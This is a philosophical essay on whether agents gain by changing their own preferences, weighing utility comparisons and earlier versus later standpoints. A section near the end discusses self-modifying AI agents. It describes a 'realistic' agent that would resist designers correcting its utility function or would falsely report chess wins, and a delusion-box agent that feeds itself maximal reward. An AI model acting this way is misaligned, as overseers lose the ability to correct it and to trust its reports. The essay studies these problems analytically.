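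Some people will not see a problem with an agent that could be satisfied with anything. A shopper choosing between identical cartons of milk has no reason to prefer one, and is no worse off for that. If every outcome is as good as any other for the agent, a theory that recommended one over the rest would be mistaken. The objection is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the outcomes differ in value, so it rests on the judgement that some satisfied lives are better than others.

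The objection is more awkward for Bricker, who wanted a theory that would guide action. He rejected the rule that a person need only prefer their own life partly because it can fail to give guidance. If someone's last act is a choice between two worlds, and they would prefer whichever world they chose, they cannot consult their preferences, because the act determines what those preferences will be. Comparing levels of satisfaction solves the problem when the person would be more satisfied in one world than in the other. But if they can become fully satisfied in either, the levels are equal, and Bricker's theory gives no more guidance than the rule he rejected.

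If changing its preferences loses the agent some utility, it again has a reason to choose one outcome over another. Suppose the agent can raise its rating of any outcome, up to 10, but loses half a unit of utility for each unit of increase. Raising beer from 4 to 10 then leaves a net utility of 7, and raising water from 1 to 10 leaves 5.5, so the agent should choose the beer. If the agent loses only a tenth of a unit for each unit of increase, beer leaves 9.4 and water 9.1. Beer is still the better choice, but its advantage has shrunk from the original 3 units to 0.3. An agent that loses very little utility by changing its preferences has only weak reasons to choose one outcome over another, and those reasons disappear when it loses nothing.

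### Choosing with nothing to choose by

So far the agent has started with a utility function. An argument by Galen Strawson rules out a purer kind of self-creation, in which an agent with no preferences chooses its first ones for reasons.

Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can make a reasoned choice about how to be, mentally speaking, without already having some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals. If the person chose those principles too, they must have had earlier principles to choose them by, and so on without end. He concludes that people cannot be truly morally responsible for how they are, because they would have to complete this endless series of choices.

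The same argument applies to utility functions. An agent with no preferences could pick a utility function by tossing a coin, but it would not control which one it got. An agent that chooses for a reason must already care about something. So no agent could have "fully self-chosen" preferences, if that means it chose, and had a reason for choosing, every preference it has ever held.

The argument for control requires only that an agent can adopt any utility function, even if it did not choose its first one. The agent can use its first preferences to select a second set and then discard the first, much as a person might learn to cook from their mother's recipes and, thirty years later, use none of them. The agent's current wants need not include any of its original ones, although the original ones explain how it came to make the change.

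A weaker form of the objection still holds. The agent in the formal argument adopts whichever utility function will give it the highest utility, so it must already have that principle of choice before it picks a function. An agent that only wanted wine, and cared nothing about reaching a high utility, would have no interest in becoming a beer lover, except perhaps as a way of getting wine. So anyone who says that a rational agent would use its control over its preferences to raise its utility has assumed that the agent starts out wanting its future preferences satisfied, whatever they turn out to be.

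This starting want also doesn't determine which outcome to choose when several offer a utility of 10. The agent's original preferences could break the tie. It might adopt only utility functions that give 10 to the feasible outcome it originally liked best. If that was beer, it would become a beer lover and drink beer. Faith could use the same tie-breaker to choose space over the pill when both routes are certain to succeed. But it would not help her when the test carries a 5% risk, because the two routes would no longer be tied.

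### Altering people instead of helping them

Faith would at least be changing herself. If satisfied preferences are all that matters morally, there is an equally good case for changing other people. Zinke illustrates this problem for preference utilitarianism with Ben, who is starving to death. We could satisfy his preferences by giving him food or by making him want to die. If only the total amount of satisfaction counts, the two options are equally good when they satisfy Ben's preferences to the same degree, and changing his preferences would be better if the food could do good elsewhere.

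Zinke does not conclude that changing people's preferences is always wrong. She imagines a teenage daughter, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't improve. A loving parent might try to interest her in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. Later, Ann is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants the mountains, he wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. Suppose each rates their favourite place 10 and the other 4, so either trip yields a total of 14. If a friend can get Ann to like the sea as much as Ben does, a trip there yields 20.

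These cases show that changing someone's preferences can be kind, but they all involve gentle means. Ann can try painting and decide that she hates it. If her father slipped a pill into her breakfast instead, most people would think much worse of him, even if the pill worked better and had no side effects. Some of the examples' appeal may therefore come from how Ann's preferences change, which a sum of satisfied preferences doesn't include.

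Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug, which Zinke quotes, involves a less gentle way of changing preferences. One person announces that he is about to improve another's life, then injects them with a drug. From then on, the victim wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he makes sure they always have one. The victim's life was not going badly before, and the drug frustrates none of their other desires.

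Zinke extends this to everyone with a preference adjustment machine, which changes all of a person's preferences in the same way that the agent was made to care about the number of fish in the Amazon. A preference utilitarian who can use the machine ought to use it on everybody, since this gives the existing population the most satisfaction it could have.

An obvious reply is that people have a second-order preference that nobody tamper with their preferences, and that violating it should count against the machine. Zinke answers that the operator only has to change the preferences in the right order. Before changing Ann's wish to be a pop star, the operator changes her wish that nobody interfere with it. If she has preferences about that wish too, the operator starts at the highest level, or if there is none, changes them all at once.

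She notes one exception to this procedure. Ann might prefer that nobody interfere with any of her preferences, including this one. The operator cannot remove that preference without going against it. But it is only one preference, and satisfying all the others could outweigh it.

Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This rule would fit most people's judgements. It would protect the starving man, allow the parent to steer Ann away from pop music and keep everyone out of the machine. But Zinke objects that a preference utilitarian has no grounds for adopting it, because it gives existing preferences priority over possible ones even though satisfying either produces the same thing. The natural justifications appeal to autonomy, identity or being the author of one's own preferences, and these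 have no obvious place in a theory on which only satisfaction matters.

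## Whether utility can be compared across different preferences

The numbers alone can't show whether an agent is better off after its preferences change, because each utility function has an arbitrary zero point and unit. When an agent becomes a beer lover, its utility goes from 4 on its old function to 8 on its new one. Dividing all the beer lover's utilities by ten gives wine 0.5, beer 0.8 and water 0.2. This changes none of the beer lover's preferences, even between gambles, but the agent's utility now falls from 4 to 0.8 when it acquires the taste.

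The inequality V(K) ≤ V(K′) is true with both sets of numbers. With the second set, however, the best utility the agent can get stays at 4, and the agent should keep its old preferences. Anyone who thinks the extra control is worth having needs a reason to use the first set.

### Why the agent's choices do not settle the matter

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* separates two kinds of comparison between people. Comparing levels means judging that one person is as well off with one option as another person is with a different option. Comparing differences means judging that the step between two options matters as much to one person as the step between two other options matters to another. The paper points out that choice behaviour is not enough to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The same is true of one agent before and after its preferences change. Its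 earlier choices reveal the relative sizes of the steps in its earlier utility function, and its later choices do the same for its later function, but it never makes a choice with both functions at once.

Even when an agent chooses to change its preferences, the choice does not measure how satisfied it will be afterwards. Suppose it pays a hypnotist £50 to make it a beer lover. This shows that, by its original preferences, it would rather be a beer lover with £50 less than stay as it is. It may expect to be more satisfied, or it may want to fit in with friends who all drink beer.

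People nevertheless make such comparisons all the time, and some are plainly true. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) note that they are both better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. They argue that such facts are a problem for the view that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. That view starts with a separate ranking for each person, and it is not obvious how a place in one person's ranking compares with a place in another's.

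Bradley (2008), in *V-comparing evaluations*, argues that the causal role of preferences in producing action justifies comparing their relative strengths. For example, if the agent would once have walked one mile to get beer instead of water and will now walk three, its preference for beer seems to have become stronger. But the extra two miles are weaker evidence if the hypnotist has also made the agent fond of walking.

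The comparison therefore needs something whose value to the agent stays the same. Economists call a good used as a unit of value a numeraire. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) uses common numeraires to put different people's utilities on one scale, but finds that when there are several numeraires, there may be several equally justifiable ways to add up those utilities. Suppose that to get beer instead of water, the agent would have travelled one mile or paid £2 before the change, and would travel three miles or pay £3 after it. The preference is now three times as strong measured in miles, but only one and a half times as strong measured in pounds.

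Even if everyone agreed on a unit of utility, it would only let us compare differences in utility between options. The difference between water and beer might have grown because beer became better for the agent, or because water became worse. The argument for control is supposed to show that the beer lover is better off, so it requires comparing levels of utility.

### Giving every function the same top and bottom

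A simple repair is to set the best outcome in every function to 1 and the worst to 0. Under this zero-one rule, the value of an outcome x is

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Dividing a function by ten, or adding 5 to all its values, now makes no difference. Applied to the three drinks, the rule gives these results:

| Utility function | Wine | Beer | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
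| Beer lover's | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

The beer drinker's utility rises from 1/3 to 1 when the drinker becomes a beer lover, so the argument for control seems to hold again.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that anyone who equates well-being with preference satisfaction has to use this rule. If utility is only an index of position in a ranking, a person at the bottom has no satisfaction, and nobody can have less than that. He also supports the rule with an example. Suppose that Jill and Ira are both at the top of their rankings, and someone claims that Jill is better off. Jill's preferences then become identical to Ira's, and she stays at the top. Her welfare should be unchanged, because her preferences are as well satisfied as before, but the claim implies that it has fallen, because she is now in the same position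 as Ira.

Weintraub argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. The case of Jill is open to challenge, because someone who thinks that one person's top can be higher than another's will also deny that Jill's welfare stays the same when she moves from one top to the other.

The rule also depends on which outcomes are in the ranking. If the ranking covered only feasible outcomes, the original agent would already have a utility of 1 from beer, the better of the two drinks it can get. Every agent that got its best feasible outcome would have a utility of 1, and neither more control over preferences nor more control over the world could raise it. Hausman instead applies the rule to everything a person has conceived of. He concedes the awkward result that people who are good at imagining bliss are worse off, and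 people who are good at imagining misery are better off.

The drinks example shows how large this effect could be. If the original agent hears of a wine that it would rate at 19, its utility from beer drops from 1/3 to 1/6. If it instead thinks of drinking ditchwater, which it would rate at −8, its utility from beer rises to 2/3. The agent could therefore raise its utility by imagining worse drinks, without changing its existing preferences or what it drinks.

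Under the zero-one rule, people do well if their favourite outcome is feasible. Someone who likes tap water best scores 1 wherever tap water is available, while someone who slightly prefers an unobtainable wine to beer may score only 0.9 with a beer, however much they enjoy it. An agent that can change its preferences can score 1 by moving any feasible outcome to the top of its ranking, whether it then wants that outcome passionately or mildly. The rule saves the argument for control only by assuming that everyone gets the same utility from their favourite outcome, which is a large part of what the argument's critics dispute.

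Indifference causes a different problem. If an agent rates every outcome 10, its best and worst outcomes have the same rating, so the formula divides zero by zero. One could assign the agent a utility of 1, because every outcome is its best, or 0, because every outcome is its worst. Looking at similar utility functions doesn't settle the choice. If the agent rates water 10.01 and everything else 10, water gets a utility of 1, but if it rates water 9.99, water gets 0. The rule therefore cannot show that the indifferent agent is as well off as possible, although this agent was the simplest example of what full control could achieve.

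Comparing utility by counting places in each agent's ranking would avoid gambles. Greaves and Lederman mention this as one form of a "structuralist" approach that they think is worth pursuing. Beer is second from the bottom for the original agent and third from the bottom for the beer lover. But if the original agent starts to distinguish still water from sparkling, beer moves up to third from the bottom for that agent too. Hausman objects that any way of counting alternatives is arbitrary, and that once the ranking includes gambles, there are infinitely many alternatives above and below anything in the middle.

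He thinks people at the same place in their rankings are often not equally well off, and he takes his result as a reason to give up the preference-satisfaction theory. So someone who agrees with him about the zero-one rule can still reject the conclusion that a new favourite makes an agent better off.

### Measuring how satisfied the agent feels

Feelings can be compared more directly. If the beer lover enjoys an evening at the pub more than the original agent did, it seems better off in at least that respect. Greaves and Lederman note that hedonists can base comparisons between people on facts such as the similarity of their brain states.

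The comparison need not be exact. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes an incomplete ordering of "psychophysical states", meant to fit people's intuitions about changes in psychological identity over time as well as comparisons between people. Such an ordering might rank being content with a beer above being in agony with toothache, but leave a contented beer drinker and a contented wine drinker unranked. An agent choosing among many possible tastes might then find several that no other taste beats, but no single best one.

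A preference can be satisfied without affecting anyone's feelings. Suppose a composer wants her lost quartet to survive, and it does, but she never finds out. Her preference is satisfied and her mood is unchanged. If only feelings count, the quartet's survival has done her no good. But if satisfied preferences count too, utility cannot be compared by feelings alone.

Someone who judges well-being only by feelings can still argue that agents benefit from controlling their preferences. An agent that can acquire more tastes may find one that brings more pleasure from the drinks it can get. But it would have no reason to adopt a utility function merely because the function assigns high numbers to beer. It would want to know how much beer lovers enjoy their beer. An agent that chose its preferences and then sat still all day, wanting nothing and feeling nothing, would be weak evidence that choosing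 them makes an agent better off.

### Preferences over whole packages

One could compare utility across different tastes by asking which combination of circumstances and tastes a person would rather have, instead of measuring satisfaction. For example, someone can prefer being an academic with an academic's tastes to being a banker with a banker's tastes. Philosophers call these extended preferences. A person's ranking of such combinations would compare lives with different tastes, and their preferences among gambles over the combinations would show the relative sizes of the differences between them. The economist John Harsanyi pioneered this idea, and Adler (2014) builds an account of comparisons between people on it in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*.

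Harsanyi thought that everyone's extended preferences would agree. Because people's tastes have causes, he expected any two people to rank packages the same way if the packages included the upbringing that produced the tastes. But a person can know what produced a taste and still not want it. Greaves and Lederman borrow an example from John Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil has the opposite priorities. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academia than a banker who loves money, even when she considers the causes of each attitude. Neil would rather be the banker. In *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome concludes that arguments from extended preferences to comparisons between people are mistaken.

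If people's extended preferences differ, a common scale requires some way to combine them, and Greaves and Lederman construct a case in which this leads to a circle. Olga and Neil each prefer their own life in situation A to their own life in situation B. But everyone, including Olga and Neil, would rather be Olga in B than Neil in A, and Neil in B than Olga in A. A theory that respects all these preferences must rank Olga's life in A above Olga's in B, Olga's in B above Neil's in A, Neil's in A above Neil's in B, and Neil's in B above Olga's in A.

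One response is to let other people's views override what Olga or Neil prefers for their own life, but that abandons the preference-satisfaction theory. Another is to require that rational people never rank a worse life above a better one. Then if two rational people disagree about a pair of lives, neither life can be better. In a large population, if even one rational person regarded education as a curse, no life could be called better for including more of it. A third response is to insist that all rational people have the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman object that this makes the theory circular, because preferences are then rational only if they match the facts about what is better, and those facts are supposed to come from rational preferences.

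Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that an agent's extended preferences can change too, so an agent deciding whether to change its own preferences can't avoid these disagreements by consulting them. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Paul assigns 1 to the best package, being a successful artist with an artist's preferences, and 0 to the worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences. He assigns 0.8 to his present life because he is indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best package and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives the successful banker's life only 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would think it the best life possible and give it 1.

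If Paul's extended preferences in each life determine how good that life is, business school improves his life from 0.8 to 1. Voorhoeve objects that this ignores Paul's present interest in what he will come to care about. As long as bankers' wants were easier to satisfy, something that made him a banker would count as more valuable to him than anything that helped him keep his love of art. If Paul's present extended preferences determine how good both lives are, business school worsens his life from 0.8 to 0.3. But once he is a banker, his life is then judged by values he no longer holds. Voorhoeve thinks that compromises between the two measures will have some of the faults of each, and suggests using a public list of goods instead, such as health, leisure, family life and the means to develop the tastes one wants.

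Another weakness of the apparent gain from 0.8 to 1 is that the two numbers come from different extended rankings. They are comparable only if the best packages in the two rankings are equally good and the worst packages are equally bad. Ranking whole packages instead of drinks therefore brings back the zero-one rule, now applied to packages.

Voorhoeve's dilemma does not arise for a hedonist who ranks every package by the pleasure it brings. If she loses her taste for fish and acquires one for steak, her extended preferences stay the same, so she can use them to compare fish with the old taste and steak with the new one. The agent in the argument for control resembles her because it always ranks packages by how well satisfied it will be, but it still needs a measure of satisfaction to play the role that pleasure plays for her. Voorhoeve also doubts that anyone should want to be like this.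 A person who ranked preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy could not be committed to a cause or a friend, because such commitments involve wanting to go on caring.

### Bykvist's inconsistency argument

A common scale would not remove every difficulty. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, derives a contradiction from two plausible principles without comparing the strength of anyone's attitudes across different lives. He starts with a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. Someone considering marriage has the opposite problem, because she will want to be single if she marries and married if she stays single. In both cases, the preferences that seem to determine which life is better depend on which life is chosen.

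The contradiction comes from a third kind of case, in which the person prefers the same life either way but feels differently about both lives. Positive numbers stand for favouring a life, negative numbers for disfavouring it and 0 for a neutral attitude. Applied to marriage, Bykvist's figures would be:

| The life she leads | Her attitude to being single | Her attitude to being married |
|---|---|---|
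| Single | 0 | −2 |
| Married | 8 | 6 |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. A life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while living it.
2. If she stayed single, she would be neutral about being single, so the single life is not good for her.
3. If she married, she would favour being married, so the married life is good for her.
4. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so the single life is not better.
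5. If a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she lived, the first life is better for her.
6. She would prefer being single whether she was single (0 against −2) or married (8 against 6), so the single life is better.

Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other. Dividing either row by ten doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument depends only on the signs of the numbers and their order within each row.

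Bykvist thinks full information would make her attitudes agree if she wants to be married only on the condition that she will still want it later. It would not do so if her preference rests on an ideal. For example, someone who believes that marriage is sacred may want to be married even in a future in which she has lost her faith.

He gives up the principle in step 5, which he calls Dominance, and offers two further cases against it. In the first, a person could live either of two lives. If she lived one, she would detest both, at −20 each. If she lived the other, she would love both, at 20 each. She is indifferent between them either way, so by the same reasoning they should be equally good for her, although she would hate living one and love living the other. In the second case, a person's ranking of three lives depends on which one she lives. As a teacher, she would rank soldiering first,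 then teaching, then farming. As a farmer, she would rank teaching first, then farming, then soldiering. As a soldier, she would rank farming first, then soldiering, then teaching. Dominance makes teaching better than farming, farming better than soldiering, and soldiering better than teaching.

Bykvist concludes that each possible self should judge only the life it actually lives. A woman deciding whether to marry should compare how she would feel about being single if she were single, which is neutral, with how she would feel about being married if she were married, which is favourable. On this view marriage is better for her, even though as a wife she would rather be single. Many people will find that hard to accept. Bykvist answers that her favourable attitude is to her married life as a whole, including any regret, so counting the regret again would be a mistake.

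### Comparisons that need no common scale

Outcomes can safely be compared within one utility function. If wine becomes available to an agent with the original function, the agent is better off by its own preferences, whatever numbers represent them. Outcomes can also be compared when several functions agree. The original agent and the beer lover both prefer beer to water, so each has a reason to want beer in the shop. But agreement leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person at different times as several selves with conflicting interests, and finds that the Pareto principle, which ranks one option above another when nobody objects, cannot compare every way of spreading consumption over time. Agreement about drinks also cannot show that a change of taste is good for someone who drinks beer both before and after it, because the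 drink is the same.

Bykvist points out that his view gives some guidance even if nobody can compare the strengths of two favourable attitudes. A life that a person would favour is better for her than one she would be neutral about, which is better than one she would disfavour. So if an agent that hates beer comes to like it, and beer is all it will ever get, the change is an improvement by this standard. If the agent already liked beer, its attitude is favourable both before and after the change, and the two cannot be ranked without a common scale.

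A ranking alone does not determine whether a person's attitude to something is positive or negative, since someone can prefer one of two things without favouring either. For example, a person may prefer not having a headache to having one, yet feel neutral about not having one. Bykvist notes that if every such preference counted as a want that was good to satisfy, people could improve their lives by creating wants not to have headaches and then satisfying them. Requiring a positive attitude prevents this.

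An indifferent agent, which assigns the same utility to every outcome, might love them all, hate them all or feel nothing about any of them. Bykvist allows favouring something to be defined as preferring it to something neutral. On that definition, the indifferent agent favours no outcome, so its life is neutral, and an agent that favours the beer it drinks is better off.

More control over preferences still cannot lower the highest value available on any common scale, but the choice of scale determines whether more control ever raises that value, and by how much. Anyone who claims such a gain must therefore explain what the scale measures and why it is the right measure of well-being, without appealing to the numbers that happened to represent the agent's preferences. In the case of the drinker who liked beer all along, they would need a reason to think that liking beer best makes the same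 glass worth more to the drinker.

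## Whether the earlier or the later preferences should judge the change

Even if everyone agrees that, on a common scale, beer is worth 4 to the original agent and 8 to the beer lover, it may be unclear whether acquiring the taste was an improvement. From the later standpoint, we judge each possible future by the preferences the agent would have in it, so the change takes the agent from 4 to 8. Bykvist's view that each possible self should judge only the life it lives is a version of this. From the earlier standpoint, we judge every future by the preferences the agent has before the change. The agent will drink beer either way, and its original function gives beer 4, so it gains nothing from the change.

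Control over preferences is worth much less when judged by the earlier preferences. Let u₀ be the agent's original utility function, and let x(u) be the outcome the agent brings about after adopting u. Adopting u is then worth u₀(x(u)). An agent that keeps u₀ brings about the feasible outcome that u₀ ranks highest, so no other function can lead to a better outcome by that ranking. Having more functions to choose from therefore never raises the agent's utility, and adopting a new one may lower it, as when an indifferent agent ends up with water.

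This calculation assumes that the feasible outcomes stay the same and that the agent always does what it ranks highest, but people often don't. Someone who wants to be healthy but gives up running every February has a good reason to try to enjoy it, because they would then run more. Judged by the earlier preferences, a new taste is good only if it brings about more of what the person already wants.

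### A certain snack or a new taste

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose someone rates apples 10, chocolate 5 and bananas 0. They can have a piece of chocolate now, or take a pill that reverses these ratings and then choose between an apple and a banana. They know that after the pill they would choose the banana, which they now rate 0 but would then rate 10.

The argument for the chocolate is that a rational person maximises the utility function they have when they choose. The apple is not really available, because by the time they could pick it, they will no longer want it. They are therefore choosing between chocolate, which they now rate 5, and a banana, which they now rate 0. On this argument, the later preferences matter only for predicting what the person will later choose, and have no authority in judging the outcome.

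The argument for the pill is that the person who takes it is the same person who will later eat the banana and rate it 10, while chocolate would give them only 5. This assumes that people have a reason to want high utility as such, whichever utility function it comes from. A critic can reply that utility only describes how much someone wants a particular thing, so offering them more utility from a different function doesn't offer them anything they want.

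Most people would probably see little wrong with taking the pill when only snacks are at stake. But suppose someone must choose between £10 and £100, where the £100 comes with the murder of everyone they love and a pill that stops them caring. If their utility depends only on money once they have taken the pill, their later preferences favour the £100. Hardly anyone would accept, but it is hard to see how someone who took the snack pill simply to get a higher utility could justify refusing.

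They can justify it if the first pill changed only their tastes. Perhaps they cared about enjoying their food, not about apples in themselves. The pill then changes which snack satisfies that want, but not the want itself. The banana brings 10 units of enjoyment and the chocolate 5, so taking the pill is better even from the earlier standpoint. On this reading, the earlier and later standpoints give different answers only when a pill changes something the person wants for its own sake, as the murderous offer does.

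In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) tells a family joke that supports this reading. He told his brother, who hated broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat broccoli, which he hated. The reply is absurd because the brother wanted pleasant food all along, and he would find broccoli pleasant once he liked it.

One could try to explain every change of preference this way, by saying people only ever want to have whatever they prefer at the time. Someone who stops loving their family would then still have the same basic want, but something else would satisfy it. On this explanation, they should take the £100 whether the choice is judged by their earlier preferences or their later ones. Pettigrew accepts the explanation for food but rejects it for values, because it gives too little weight to what people currently care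 about.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

People who design artificial agents have to choose a standpoint explicitly, because the agent needs a formula for evaluating its future. Everitt and colleagues compared three such formulas. In words, the value of an action together with a choice of the next utility function is:

- hedonistic agent: the expected utility of this step by the *next* function, plus γ times the value of the remaining steps, each by the function the agent will have chosen for it;
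- ignorant agent: the expected utility of this step by the *current* function, plus γ times the value of the remaining steps by that same function, on the assumption that the agent will go on choosing as it does now;
- realistic agent: the same as for the ignorant agent, except that it assumes the changed agent will make the later choices.

The hedonistic agent takes the later standpoint and the other two take the earlier one.

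The drinks example shows how much the formulas differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, let wine be worth 1, beer 0.4 and water 0.1. The agent has one drink at each step, wine is never available, and γ is 0.9, so a constant utility of 0.4 adds up to 4. If the agent adopts the utility function that gives 1 to everything, it will have one last beer and then drink water, because the tap is nearer than the fridge.

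| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of adopting the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 4 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 4 | 4 |
| Realistic | 4 | 1.3 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function because every later drink will then count as 1. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it thinks it will go on drinking beer. The realistic agent foresees that it will switch to water, and it refuses the change because one beer is worth 0.4 and the water that follows adds only 0.9.

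Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, if any, as judged by its original utility function. Suppose the agent is considering a new way of choosing that would do worse than its present one after some observation it thinks possible. Its present way is already the best by its current utility function, so it would do at least as well as the new one after every other observation and better after that one. Switching therefore has a lower expected value, and the agent does not switch. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal agent would not modify itself.

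Becoming a beer lover could be one of these harmless changes. If there is no chance of wine, the agent drinks beer either way, so the original function assigns the same value to changing and not changing. If wine might become available, the realistic agent has to refuse the change, because a beer lover would still choose beer.

The theorem also assumes that utility does not depend on the preference changes themselves. Someone who wants to become a person who likes beer has a preference about the change itself, so the theorem does not apply to them. They could welcome the change even when judging it by their earlier preferences.

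Everitt and colleagues measured every agent's performance by its original utility function, so these results don't prove that the earlier standpoint is the rational one. They pointed out that the realistic agent's success by that measure is nearly a tautology. The measure makes sense for a designer who wants a chess program to keep playing chess, but a person deciding whether to change their own preferences has no designer whose wishes would settle the question.

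Even designers would have some complaints about the realistic agent. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If it was supposed to improve its function by learning, it would want to change itself so that it no longer learned. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might still cheat by altering the chess program to report wins it had not earned.

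Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes how an agent could cheat with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets it control what it observes. An agent that wants a high reward signal will use the box to show itself the maximum reward. It will do so at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, that threshold is about 67%. The agent's goal has not changed, but it now has little reason to care about anything except staying able to use the box. So keeping the same preferences doesn't guarantee that an agent will go on doing anything useful, particularly if its preferences were about its own inputs.

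### Perfect satisfaction in return for one's abilities

In 2011, Orseau and Ring also proposed the Simpleton Gambit, a deal that offers an agent the highest possible utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action at every step. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch compared how several agents would respond to a version of the deal that changes their utility functions.

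Suppose an agent has ten steps left and expects a utility of 0.6 from each. If it became a simpleton, it would achieve only 0.1 per step by its current utility function, but its new function would give it 1 at every step after the first.

An agent that adds up the utility it will have at each step accepts the change, because 0.1 + 9 × 1 = 9.1 is more than 6. It would refuse only if it lost more at the first step than it gained over the rest. An agent that judges its whole history by its final function always accepts, and in this case it counts all ten steps at 1, for a total of 10. A reader replying to Heinisch described an agent that judges by its current function and correctly predicts its later choices. This agent refuses, because it values accepting at 1 (ten steps at 0.1) and refusing at 6 (ten steps at 0.6).

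Heinisch provisionally preferred the agent that adds up its utility at each step. She thought it resembled people, who sometimes choose bliss over the power to achieve more, especially when they could not have achieved much anyway. She also noted that self-help books often advise people to choose goals for the happiness that achieving them will bring. Another reader objected that such an agent would seek out large, easily satisfied utility functions whenever it could influence which ones it had.

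LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a different version of the deal, in which the reward is valuable under the agent's existing utility function. A doctor who wants to end malaria might agree to spend the rest of her life in a coma if that would end it. She would get what she wants, so accepting is ordinary maximisation and doesn't require any view about which preferences should judge a change. If the deal only made her content with malaria, her earlier preferences would give her no reason to accept it.

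### When an agent would keep its utility function

The refusal to change is sometimes stated as a general law. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote that there is almost a theorem that an expected utility maximiser is stable when it can modify itself or build successors. Like the realistic agent, it refuses to change because a successor with other goals would usually do less to achieve its current ones.

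Armstrong listed several exceptions. The utility function must be "reasonable", which presumably rules out one that rewards the agent for changing it. Other agents must care only about what the agent decides, not how it works inside. For example, if an employer can tell who really loves the job and hires only them, an applicant who wants the salary has a reason to start loving the job. The agent must not be under social pressure to become something different. Its limited memory and computing power must not affect what it wants, and it must be able to trust its future self. Armstrong also set aside bargains between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other. A reader added that an agent might risk altering its preferences by accident if a modification's expected benefits were large enough.

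Armstrong thought the result was stronger in the opposite direction. An agent that does not behave like an expected utility maximiser is under pressure to become one, because others can exploit its inconsistencies. This pressure is weak over a single decision but strong over trillions of related ones. Once the agent becomes a maximiser, it may not maximise the utility function it roughly followed before. An agent with inconsistent preferences can therefore end up with stable ones that its earlier self would not have chosen.

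People meet hardly any of Armstrong's conditions. We have limited memories, we live under constant social pressure, and our friends and employers care about what we are like inside. The near-theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a rational person would keep the same preferences for life.

### Where each standpoint leads

The main problem with judging the change by the earlier preferences is that the same rule would apply at every age, including childhood. A six-year-old who wants to drive trains might foresee that by thirty she will have lost interest in them and will be happily teaching history. By her present preferences this is a loss, and she would fix her preferences for life if she could. An adult who had done this at six would now be driving trains and would think she had been right.

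An ordinary thirty-year-old who wanted to drive trains as a child may now want to teach. If she judges a further change by the preferences she holds before it, her wish to teach counts and her childhood wish does not. Only people who can prevent their preferences from changing risk being bound by what they wanted as children. If an agent always judges changes by its earlier preferences, those preferences will therefore change less the more control it has over them. With full control, it will keep them stable except where a change would serve its existing aims.

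The six-year-old might avoid this problem if she also wanted to grow up and see things differently. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, his preferences will drift towards hers. His present second-order preferences favour this change, so he can welcome it before it happens.

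But second-order preferences can change too. Someone may prefer to stay childless and be glad to have that preference, and then, as a parent, prefer having a child and be glad to have that preference. A third-order preference can't settle which of the two second-order preferences should count, because it might also change.

We sometimes think an earlier self should bind a later one. Pettigrew retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian count, a socialist who is due to inherit vast estates. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later he does ask. Parfit thought she should keep her promise, which suggests that the older man has no authority to release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

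Judging by the later preferences has the opposite problem, because it allows a change to justify itself. If an injustice is hard to remove, an easy way to do well by this standard is to come to approve of it. By one test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it influences would approve of it. According to a paper by Pettigrew, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

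In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She could argue that if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and will not wish for a different one, so she will be glad she did it. She probably will be glad, but the argument is poor because she would be just as glad if she waited, and because it ignores how strongly she now wants a child who will not get cancer.

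Pettigrew thinks the later standpoint can also undervalue long projects. In his example, Chinara would love to have written a novel, but she doesn't enjoy writing, and other writers have told her that she will stop caring about having written one as soon as she finishes. If each moment is judged only by what she wants and has at that moment, the novel never does her any good, because she stops wanting it once she has it. Yet it doesn't seem irrational for her to spend years working towards something she values the whole time. An agent could avoid this difficulty by rating its whole life at each moment instead of only the moment itself, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each rating.

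### Weighing past, present and future selves

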